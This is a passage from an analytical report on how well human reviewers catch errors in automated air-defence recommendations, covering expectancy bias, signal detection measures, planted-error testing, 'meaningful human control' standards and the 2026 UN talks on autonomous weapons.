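|---|---|---|
| Calm briefing | 5% | 25% |
| Attack briefing | 20% | 60% |

The attack briefing alone adds 15 percentage points and the wrong recommendation alone adds 20, but together they add 55. The extra 20 points come from the combination, perhaps because a recommendation seems more credible when it matches the briefing. An auditor who tested only crews with both would have seen 60% and might have attributed the whole figure to the machine.

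A wrong recommendation to hold fire provides a useful check. If the crew expects an attack and the data show a missile, but the officer holds fire because the system labels it "friendly", expectation cannot explain the decision.

The rise from 5% to 20% does not prove bias either, because a credible warning should make a crew somewhat readier to fire. On some tracks, the officer should enter a reading, such as "climbing" or "descending", before he decides. If crews given the attack briefing read "descending" more often on the same climbing track, the expectation has changed how they read the data. He should not do this on every track, because entering a reading may itself make him more careful.

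A crew's recent experience can influence it more than a briefing does. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual building and left similar harmless ones alone. The students trained with an average of either two or six explosive cylinders, then were told accurately whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Those who faced fewer than in training removed more harmless cylinders, even though they had been told to expect the drop. A crew that has spent a week shooting down simulated missiles may likewise go on expecting them after a briefing that describes a low threat, so the auditor has to control the earlier exercises as well as the briefing.

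### Separating skill from willingness to refuse

Signal detection theory, which CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, traces to radar work in the Second World War, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. It starts with two rates:

hit rate H = wrong recommendations refused ÷ all wrong recommendations

false-alarm rate F = right recommendations refused ÷ all right recommendations

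A "hit" here is a caught error and has nothing to do with a missile reaching its target.

Suppose each recommendation arouses some suspicion in the officer. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones. The criterion (c) is how much suspicion the officer needs before he refuses, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means he is reluctant to refuse.

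d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Here is an illustrative officer, reviewing 1,000 recommendations of which 1% are wrong:

| | With time | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused (H) | 60% | 30% |
| Right recommendations refused (F) | 5% | 1% |
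| Sensitivity d' | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Errors stopped, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct actions stopped, out of 990 | About 50 | About 10 |

Under pressure, the reviewer catches half as many wrong recommendations, mainly because he needs much stronger suspicion before he refuses one. He can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones almost as well as before. More training in reading tracks would do little to make him readier to refuse, but changing the default or his instructions might do more.

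The display can also shift a reviewer's decision threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses. People using the second kind had thresholds similar to those of people with no AI, which gives some support for showing officers rival explanations when there is time.

Even with time to think, the officer stops eight correct actions for every wrong one. Together, he and the machine get about 947 of the 1,000 decisions right, compared with 983 when he is under pressure. The machine alone gets 990 right, so if accuracy were all that mattered, the navy should remove the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds, in a general model, that people do better by taking more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are.

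The case for keeping the officer is that some mistakes kill far more people than others. Suppose each wrong shot would kill 290 people on an airliner, and each attack that gets through would kill 37. With time, the officer saves 1,740 lives by stopping wrong shots and loses about 1,830 by stopping correct ones. Under pressure, he saves 870 and loses about 370, so he does better because he refuses fewer shots. But if the ship's other weapons would stop half of the attacks he lets through, the losses halve and he does better with time, saving a net total of about 820 lives compared with about 690 under pressure.

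Whether a criterion is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on how harmful each kind of wrong decision is and how often recommendations are wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best setting based on these two factors. Before the test, a navy should state how harmful it considers each kind of wrong decision, while nobody knows which answer would make the crew look good.

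d' cannot be calculated directly for an officer who catches all ten planted errors, because z is infinite at a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong recommendations. If it does not, d' can change when only the criterion has moved, so a difference as small as 1.90 against 1.80 is weak evidence of a difference in sensitivity.

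### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same in 2007 when people looked for tools among other objects. People missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. A second group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10% at those same rates. Many of the misses were slips of the hand by people who were used to pressing "absent" and realised their mistake a moment later.

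If reviewers who are used to pressing "accept" make the same slip, a button to undo their last answer would be a simple safeguard. The Vincennes crew would have had time to use one, since 17 seconds passed between the turning of the firing key and the launch.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran what is probably the closest civilian equivalent of the test described here. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's 14 radiologists. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

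Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than rarity. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, although one might expect them to try harder with patients they believed were real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. This shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people miss rare targets because their attention drifts when there is seldom anything to find.

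The frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A combat system that is wrong 1% of the time might confuse an airliner with a fighter only once in 10,000 recommendations, and its reviewers would be less prepared for that error than for more common ones.

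Airports already use Threat Image Projection systems, which add pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners at once when they find a planted one. Supervisors use the scores to decide who needs more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting targets also changes performance. Students looking for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones. The benefit was largest for the kind of target they planted most often.

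A test with many planted errors makes reviewers look better than they are, because it leads them to expect errors and look for them. If a crew catches 90% of errors in a session where half of the recommendations are wrong, the navy may also conclude that review makes a poor system safe, even though the same crew might catch far fewer errors with a system that is usually right.

A navy could use this to improve detection by planting errors in routine training, as long as they resemble the system's real ones. But planting errors may not be the best use of its money, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each scan.

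A realistic test should save the results for the debrief, because officers at sea seldom find out quickly whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every answer, which mostly reminded them that targets were rare.

### How many errors to plant

Catching every planted error proves little if there were only a few. An officer who misses 10% of errors has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9^29). If he does catch all 29, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that his miss rate is below 10%. To show that it is below 1%, he would have to catch 299 in a row. If he misses one error, the test needs 46 planted errors to support the 10% claim and 473 to support the 1% claim.

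The next table shows how long that takes if the system makes one recommendation a minute.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations needed for 29 errors | Recommendations needed for 299 errors | Time for 299 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | 598 | 10 hours |
| 10% | 290 | 2,990 | 50 hours |
| 1% | 2,900 | 29,900 | 498 hours |

The realistic test is therefore impractical for almost everyone. Several crews can share the work, but the result is then an average across crews and could hide a bad one. Testing reviewers on 299 versions of the same mistake also doesn't show how they would handle a different one.

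To compare two conditions, an auditor needs to plant about 42 wrong recommendations in each. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in the share reviewers catch. Testing every combination of two briefings, two time limits and two kinds of error takes eight conditions, or about 336 planted errors in all.

An auditor can estimate the hit rate for a realistic session by combining its false-alarm rate with a d' measured in a short session full of errors. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure even when errors are rare, because right recommendations are plentiful in any exercise. With a d' of 1.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the officer should catch about 33% of errors. This estimate is valid only if the rarity of errors changes the officer's criterion but not d'.

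Data from the mammogram study can test this shortcut. In the laboratory, the radiologists found 88% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases, which gives a d' of 1.79. In normal work they flagged 20% of the healthy cases, so the shortcut predicts that they would miss 17% of the cancers, but they missed 30%. Chance or other differences between the settings might explain the gap, but underestimating misses is dangerous, so a navy that uses the shortcut should still run at least one long exercise with rare errors.

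### What is public about military testing

In its February 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense advises testers to measure users' trust in an AI system under different conditions, to test with unusually heavy workloads as far as safety allows, and to check whether users know the system's limits. The department defines trust as well calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches the system's performance.

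Comparing only an officer's overall acceptance rate with the system's accuracy can mislead testers. An officer who accepts 99% of the recommendations from a system that is right 99% of the time would seem perfectly calibrated. But if he picks the 1% to refuse at random, he will catch only about 1% of the errors. Testers also need to know whether the recommendations he refused were the wrong ones, which they can check by planting errors.

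Kahn and colleagues ran their West Point experiment in May 2025. Larwood and colleagues published their list of failures that December. The list used an imaginary air traffic control system as its example and included no test results.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them, and it has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests. The office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

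GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These findings concern weapons in general, and Defense News notes that they show a risk, not a known case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Still, a test with hundreds of planted errors needs scenario writers, long simulator sessions and people who understand human error, and the small office will find it harder to insist on one. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster weapons-buying routes.

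### Whether an exercise can stand in for fear

Test staff can reproduce noise, fatigue and time pressure in a simulator, but officers still know that no missile will hit them and that they won't kill 290 people on an airliner.

Experiments with threats far milder than combat give limited reassurance. To create stress, Tai and colleagues sounded an alarm, warned of explosions that could cut a rescue attempt short and secretly slowed the students' movement. Outdated expectations led the students to make the same kind of error in these sessions as in the quiet ones. In the earlier study of military personnel, the threat of an electric shock did not make people worse at telling friend from enemy.

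The absence of fear in a quiet test room weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail. If a crew accepts most wrong recommendations there, there is little reason to expect fear to make it more careful. A crew that catches nearly all of them has shown that the task is possible in the time available, but not that it would do as well when afraid.

Ships could narrow the gap by recording every recommendation and answer in real operations. Larwood and colleagues similarly suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. The navy often won't know which recommendations were wrong, but it can still count refusals. The illustrative officer refuses about 5.6% of all recommendations when he has time and 1.3% under pressure. Suppose a crew's refusal rate fell that far between the exercise and the Red Sea, while the mix of tracks stayed similar and the system became no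 more accurate. The crew's exercise score would then no longer be a good guide to how many errors it was catching.

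## How to judge whether human control is meaningful

Planted errors can be used to measure how often a reviewer catches a machine's mistakes, but not to decide how often is enough for human control to be meaningful. Campaigners, diplomats and some governments want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what that requires and whether it applies to each shot or to a whole operation.

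### Where the standard comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 by calling for such control over "individual attacks". Later that year it said that the people planning and carrying out an attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and why the system suggested that target. It also said that a human must start the attack with a positive action, and that those who judge the information must be accountable for the result.

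People can disagree about what counts as one "attack". A captain has to approve every missile launch if each is a separate attack, but may only need to switch the system on if defending the ship for two hours counts as one attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven judge control by two conditions, tracking and tracing, rather than by whether a person presses the button. Tracking means that the crew and machine together respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who designed and deployed the system. If a captain wants to stop attackers and spare airliners, the outcome should change when the aircraft is an airliner instead of an attacker. Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew they could fairly be held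 responsible.

The captain of the Vincennes met much of Article 36's list, since he fired the missiles himself and knew he would be held accountable for it. But he heard that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing, so his decision did not track the relevant fact. Expectancy bias can deprive someone of control in this sense even when they have the authority, the time and the data.

### Questions an assessor can check

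Bode and Watts add that reviewers need to know the system's weaknesses and be able to question its choices. The table presents all these requirements as questions, with a case from air defence in which the answer was no or doubtful.

| Question | How to check | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Could the person get information that separates this target from a harmless one? | Give experts the same screens and no time limit | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw mostly data that fitted the wrong label |
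| Was there time to read it and act? | Time each step and subtract the launch delay | A supersonic missile appears over the horizon |
| Did the person understand the system and its current faults? | Question the watch without notice | The Gettysburg's new watchstanders did not know that IFF was failing |
| Would a refusal have stopped the shot? | Refuse one in an exercise and watch the launcher | Iran's launcher could fire at Flight 752 without the required approval |
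| Can somebody fairly answer for each setting and order? | Record names before the engagement | Patriot's overly broad missile settings misled a crew that had not written them |
| Would a harmless target have led to a different decision? | Plant wrong recommendations | The Vincennes crew reported a climbing airliner as descending |

An assessor should ask these questions separately for each kind of mistake. A reviewer may have time to notice that a supposed sea-skimming missile is at 12,000 feet, but not to find out that it is a friendly jet. The assessor also can't average the answers, because even a well-informed reviewer has no control if the launcher doesn't respond to his commands.

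The last question has a numerical answer. With time to think, the officer in the earlier example refused 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, a gap of 55 percentage points. Under pressure, the gap fell to 29 points. If it fell to zero, his decisions would not depend on whether the machine was right. Neither Article 36 nor the two philosophers set a minimum acceptable gap, so a navy has to choose one and justify it.

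### National rules and the UN draft

The US Department of Defense last fully revised its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve each target. Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them.

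That policy is due to change. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. The new version was still unpublished in late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which summarizes Washington Post reporting.

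More than 50 states have endorsed a legally non-binding Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. They say they will train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also test weapons in realistic simulations, reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and be able to deactivate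 a weapon in time.

The draft of July 2026 kept much of this. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, praised the draft's detail on human control, especially the requirement that a weapon identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a provision that only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission.

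The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after late cuts. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last 15 hours. According to Yu, the cuts removed the wording on predictable and reliable operation, the provisions on ethics, and a requirement that humans review military targets selected by AI before an attack. Austria's delegate broadly confirmed this in public, complaining of "important paragraphs deleted" and last-minute changes, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

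In the same transcript, the group's chair says that even after the cuts, the report still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. He also mentions measures to reduce risk, but does not say whether they cover automation bias. Another United Nations transcript shows that the provision on automation bias was still in the draft during the final session, when a delegation spoke in its favour.

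EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition as covering weapons and technology that together are "capable of" finding, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Before the report was adopted, the chair told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a ship's system with a lethal automatic mode is covered even when the captain approves every shot, so adding an approval button would not take it outside the rules.

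The definition may also cover sensors and computers on other ships that feed data to the weapon. EJIL: Talk! questions whether states intended this, since legal reviews might then have to include equipment that is not itself a weapon. A wide review makes sense for air defence, because an assessor who examined only the Gettysburg's missiles and launchers would have missed its failing IFF and data link.

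### What the review conference decided

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will decide only afterwards whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

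The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but any one member can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a failure. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward".

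Russia accepts that human control is important, but told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, a government could call any of the arrangements in this report meaningful control. The new mandate does not rule that out, and it creates no duty for a ship's designer. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to take precautions in an attack.

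Those laws protect civilians, so they would not have addressed every case here, such as a navy mistakenly shooting down its own fighter. Directive 3000.09 is broader because it aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include hits on anyone the operators did not mean to target.

### A bias that the rules leave out

None of these texts specifically addresses expectations that come from a briefing or the rest of the crew. The 2025 draft lists automation bias separately from "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", and its training provisions deal with how the weapon works. The Political Declaration also names automation bias. Directive 3000.09 includes human error among the causes of failure, a category broad enough to cover a misread altitude but of little help to a designer.

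Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and welcomed the UN provision on it. The threat is real, but on the Vincennes the system showed the correct altitude and the crew misreported it. A navy could follow a rule on automation bias by training its officers to doubt the machine. If that training also made them doubt a correct reading that an aircraft was climbing steadily, it could make a mistake like the one on the Vincennes more likely.

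A better provision would require states to reduce the effect of expectations on how people read data, whatever their source. States could comply by having someone who has not heard the first assessment read a different sensor, by telling the crew on watch about equipment faults, and by varying the briefing in tests. The December 2025 draft already called for realistic simulations, so adding misleading intelligence to them would not require a new kind of obligation.

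### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already made minimal human control normal. Over decades, armies and navies automated their air defences, and operators went from controlling weapons to supervising them. Few governments objected, so a few seconds of supervision came to seem like acceptable control, though no one had openly decided that it was.

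The rules partly support this argument. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons from its special review. In September 2026 Turkey accepted the UN text on the understanding that it allows autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection". Turkey also denied that the text requires constant, direct human control.

But accepting automatic fire at missiles doesn't commit a state to accepting it against people. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, giving missiles as an example. A state can accept those limits and still let a ship defend itself automatically against missiles.

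Bode and Watts say that Patriot crews became poorly informed supervisors, and the human-factors evidence supports this. Giving people more of the work would not necessarily fix the problem, because the Vincennes crew identified the aircraft themselves and got it wrong. Reviewers gain control when they have an independent source of information and the time to use it.

### Control exercised before the engagement

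Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the last person in the process. A pilot who releases a guided bomb may never see the target and may depend on the analysts, planners and lawyers who chose it. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues similarly treat control as something that several people exercise before and during an engagement.

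In air defence, people can exercise control in advance by setting rules of engagement, zones, target types and firing modes. This also gives them more time to think. A captain who has an afternoon to decide can compare rival explanations and ask the carrier about its flight plans.

Human control exercised before an engagement is also open to expectancy bias. Examples are the 1988 standing order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" and the worldwide missile settings on the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Each built an assumption into every later decision, and the crews who inherited it had little opportunity to question it. A bad setting affects every track that meets its criteria, so it can cause more errors than a crew misreading a single track.

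The main advantage of settings is that a navy can test them in bulk. It can replay recorded air traffic through the software and count the harmless tracks that would have drawn fire. If there are none in about 30,000 independent tracks, the navy can be 95% confident that the true rate for that kind of traffic is below one in 10,000. A human reviewer judging one track a minute would need 500 hours to get through that many. The replay would not show how the software would behave if a sensor failed in a new way or the traffic changed.

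### Whether a rushed reviewer only absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the human takes the blame, though they may have had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

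Human reviewers do not always take the blame for a shootdown, but an institution can easily let them. Officials faulted the Patriot officer who did not abort a missile within seconds and the operator who shot down Flight 752, but not the crew that shot down the Tornado. After the Gettysburg shootdown, an admiral accepted part of the blame.

Others defend even a brief review because it prevents some errors. The West Point cadets, for example, had ten seconds or less but seldom followed wrong advice in the easier rounds. However, they worked in better conditions than most reviewers get.

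The two positions are compatible. In the example, the officer under pressure stopped three of ten wrong shots. That is a good reason to keep him, provided he does not stop too many correct shots. The seven he missed are not automatically his fault. If experts could not have caught an error in the time he had, whoever chose the sensors, the deadline or the display is responsible.

Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, proposed in 2022 that agencies demonstrate that people can provide this oversight before relying on it. The same requirement is reasonable for weapons. Without such evidence, a navy may use a human reviewer to justify buying a system it would not trust to fire by itself.

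### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In both wars, the public dispute is mostly about attacks on ground targets, where a commander can often choose how long a review takes, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile. The urgency of missile defence therefore does not justify a short review when the target is a building or person that will still be there an hour later.

The Israeli army wrote in 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly in Gaza. *'Lavender'*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described a system that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

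The army denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an order to examine each target does not show how long analysts spent on it. Time-stamped records of the reviews, including refusals, would be much better evidence than either account.

If the allegation is accurate, the review was flawed in what it checked as well as in how long it took. Suppose the system wrongly marks ten people, nine of them men. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male will stop one of the ten errors, whether he takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. An air-defence officer can learn more by looking at an altitude plot for four seconds, because a climb is evidence about whether the aircraft is attacking.

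Less is public about human review in the war with Iran. Yu cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither that report nor Kahn and colleagues' account of the Maven Smart System states how many people reviewed each target, what they could see or how often they refused to approve one.

Nobody can answer those questions from the number of targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if one person reviewed them all. Fifty reviewers working around the clock would have 72 minutes for each. Some of the targets may also have come from older lists that analysts had already checked. The figure is a good reason to ask for the review records, but it does not show that the review was superficial.

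### One ship with twelve seconds

In a hypothetical case, a warship guards tankers in a strait, beneath an airline route and near a carrier whose jets return at night. Its designers based the review time on the fastest likely threat, the supersonic sea-skimming missile in the earlier calculation, which left 15 seconds for the decision and the launch. Launching an interceptor from this ship takes three seconds, so they gave the reviewer 12 seconds for every recommendation.

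#### Approving each shot

The reviewer needs two seconds to read the recommendation, four to read the altitude plot and two to approve or refuse. That leaves him four seconds, too few for the 15-second voice check with the carrier.

Suppose the system labels an airliner as a sea-skimming missile, but the plot shows it at 12,000 feet and climbing, which rules out that kind of missile. The reviewer has the information and just enough time to catch the error, so his control over it can be meaningful if tests show that he usually does.

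Suppose a friendly jet with a failed transponder comes back low over the water. The operator's plot shows a low, level track heading for the ship, as it would for a missile. Only the carrier can tell him what it is, and he does not have time to ask. He can approve or refuse the shot, but he has no meaningful control over this error. If he has also been warned of an attack that night, he is even more likely to approve.

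He may also freeze when the missile is real, and then the ship won't fire. Requiring his approval therefore adds a risk to the ship but gives him little ability to save the jet.

#### Limits set beforehand

In the afternoon, the captain allows the system to fire by itself only at tracks below 100 feet moving faster than 900 knots. The permission covers one sector, allows no more than four engagements and expires after two hours. The reviewer can still stop a shot. Any engagement outside these limits needs the reviewer's approval, with a deadline that depends on the track's speed.

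Airliners fly too high to meet these limits, and returning jets fly too slowly. A subsonic missile also falls outside them, but it leaves the reviewer on this ship 51 seconds. He can read the recommendation and the plot, call the carrier and give his answer in 23 seconds. The friendly jet now gets this check, which could keep the ship from shooting it down.

Much of that improvement comes from replacing the 12-second deadline, and the designers could have replaced it while still requiring approval for every shot. The arrangements would then differ only for very fast, very low tracks. Almost no harmless aircraft flies that fast and low, so the speed that shortens the reviewer's time is also strong evidence of an attack.

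The main remaining danger is a false track, such as one caused by interference or by joining readings from two aircraft. A reviewer with 12 seconds to look at the same false data would probably not catch it. The captain can instead require a second sensor of a different kind to confirm the track before the system fires, which takes none of the reviewer's time if both sensors already cover the area.

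| Question | Approval in 12 seconds | Narrow limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Enough for the airliner, not for the jet | Flight plans, traffic records and a second sensor |
| Time | Eight seconds of reading and answering, no outside check | Hours for the limits; 51 seconds for a subsonic track |
| Understanding | Depends on the handover | The captain can question technicians before setting the limits |
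| Power to refuse | Yes, but no answer also stops a needed shot | Captain can refuse the mode; reviewer has a short veto |
| Responsibility | Reviewer, for errors he could have seen | Captain for the limits, designers for how the system applies them |
| Response to the facts | Planted errors | Replayed traffic, then planted errors for the rest |

The limits give people more control in this case, but only while the limits stay narrow. If the captain hears that every friendly aircraft has landed and lowers the minimum speed to catch subsonic missiles, a jet returning late could exceed that speed. The ship would then fire without anyone's approval, repeating the Gettysburg's mistake with one less chance to stop it. The limits should therefore depend on what harmless aircraft can physically do, not on where the crew believes they are. Anyone who wants to widen the limits should first have to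 get the carrier's current count of aircraft in the air.

Someone who believes a human must judge every target will still reject this arrangement. That is a coherent moral position, but on this ship it would mean relying on a reviewer who cannot tell a false track from a real one in the 12 seconds he has. If the Navy accepts automatic fire here, the captain should sign the limits on it and record the reasons for them, and investigators in any inquiry should examine that record before the reviewer's actions.
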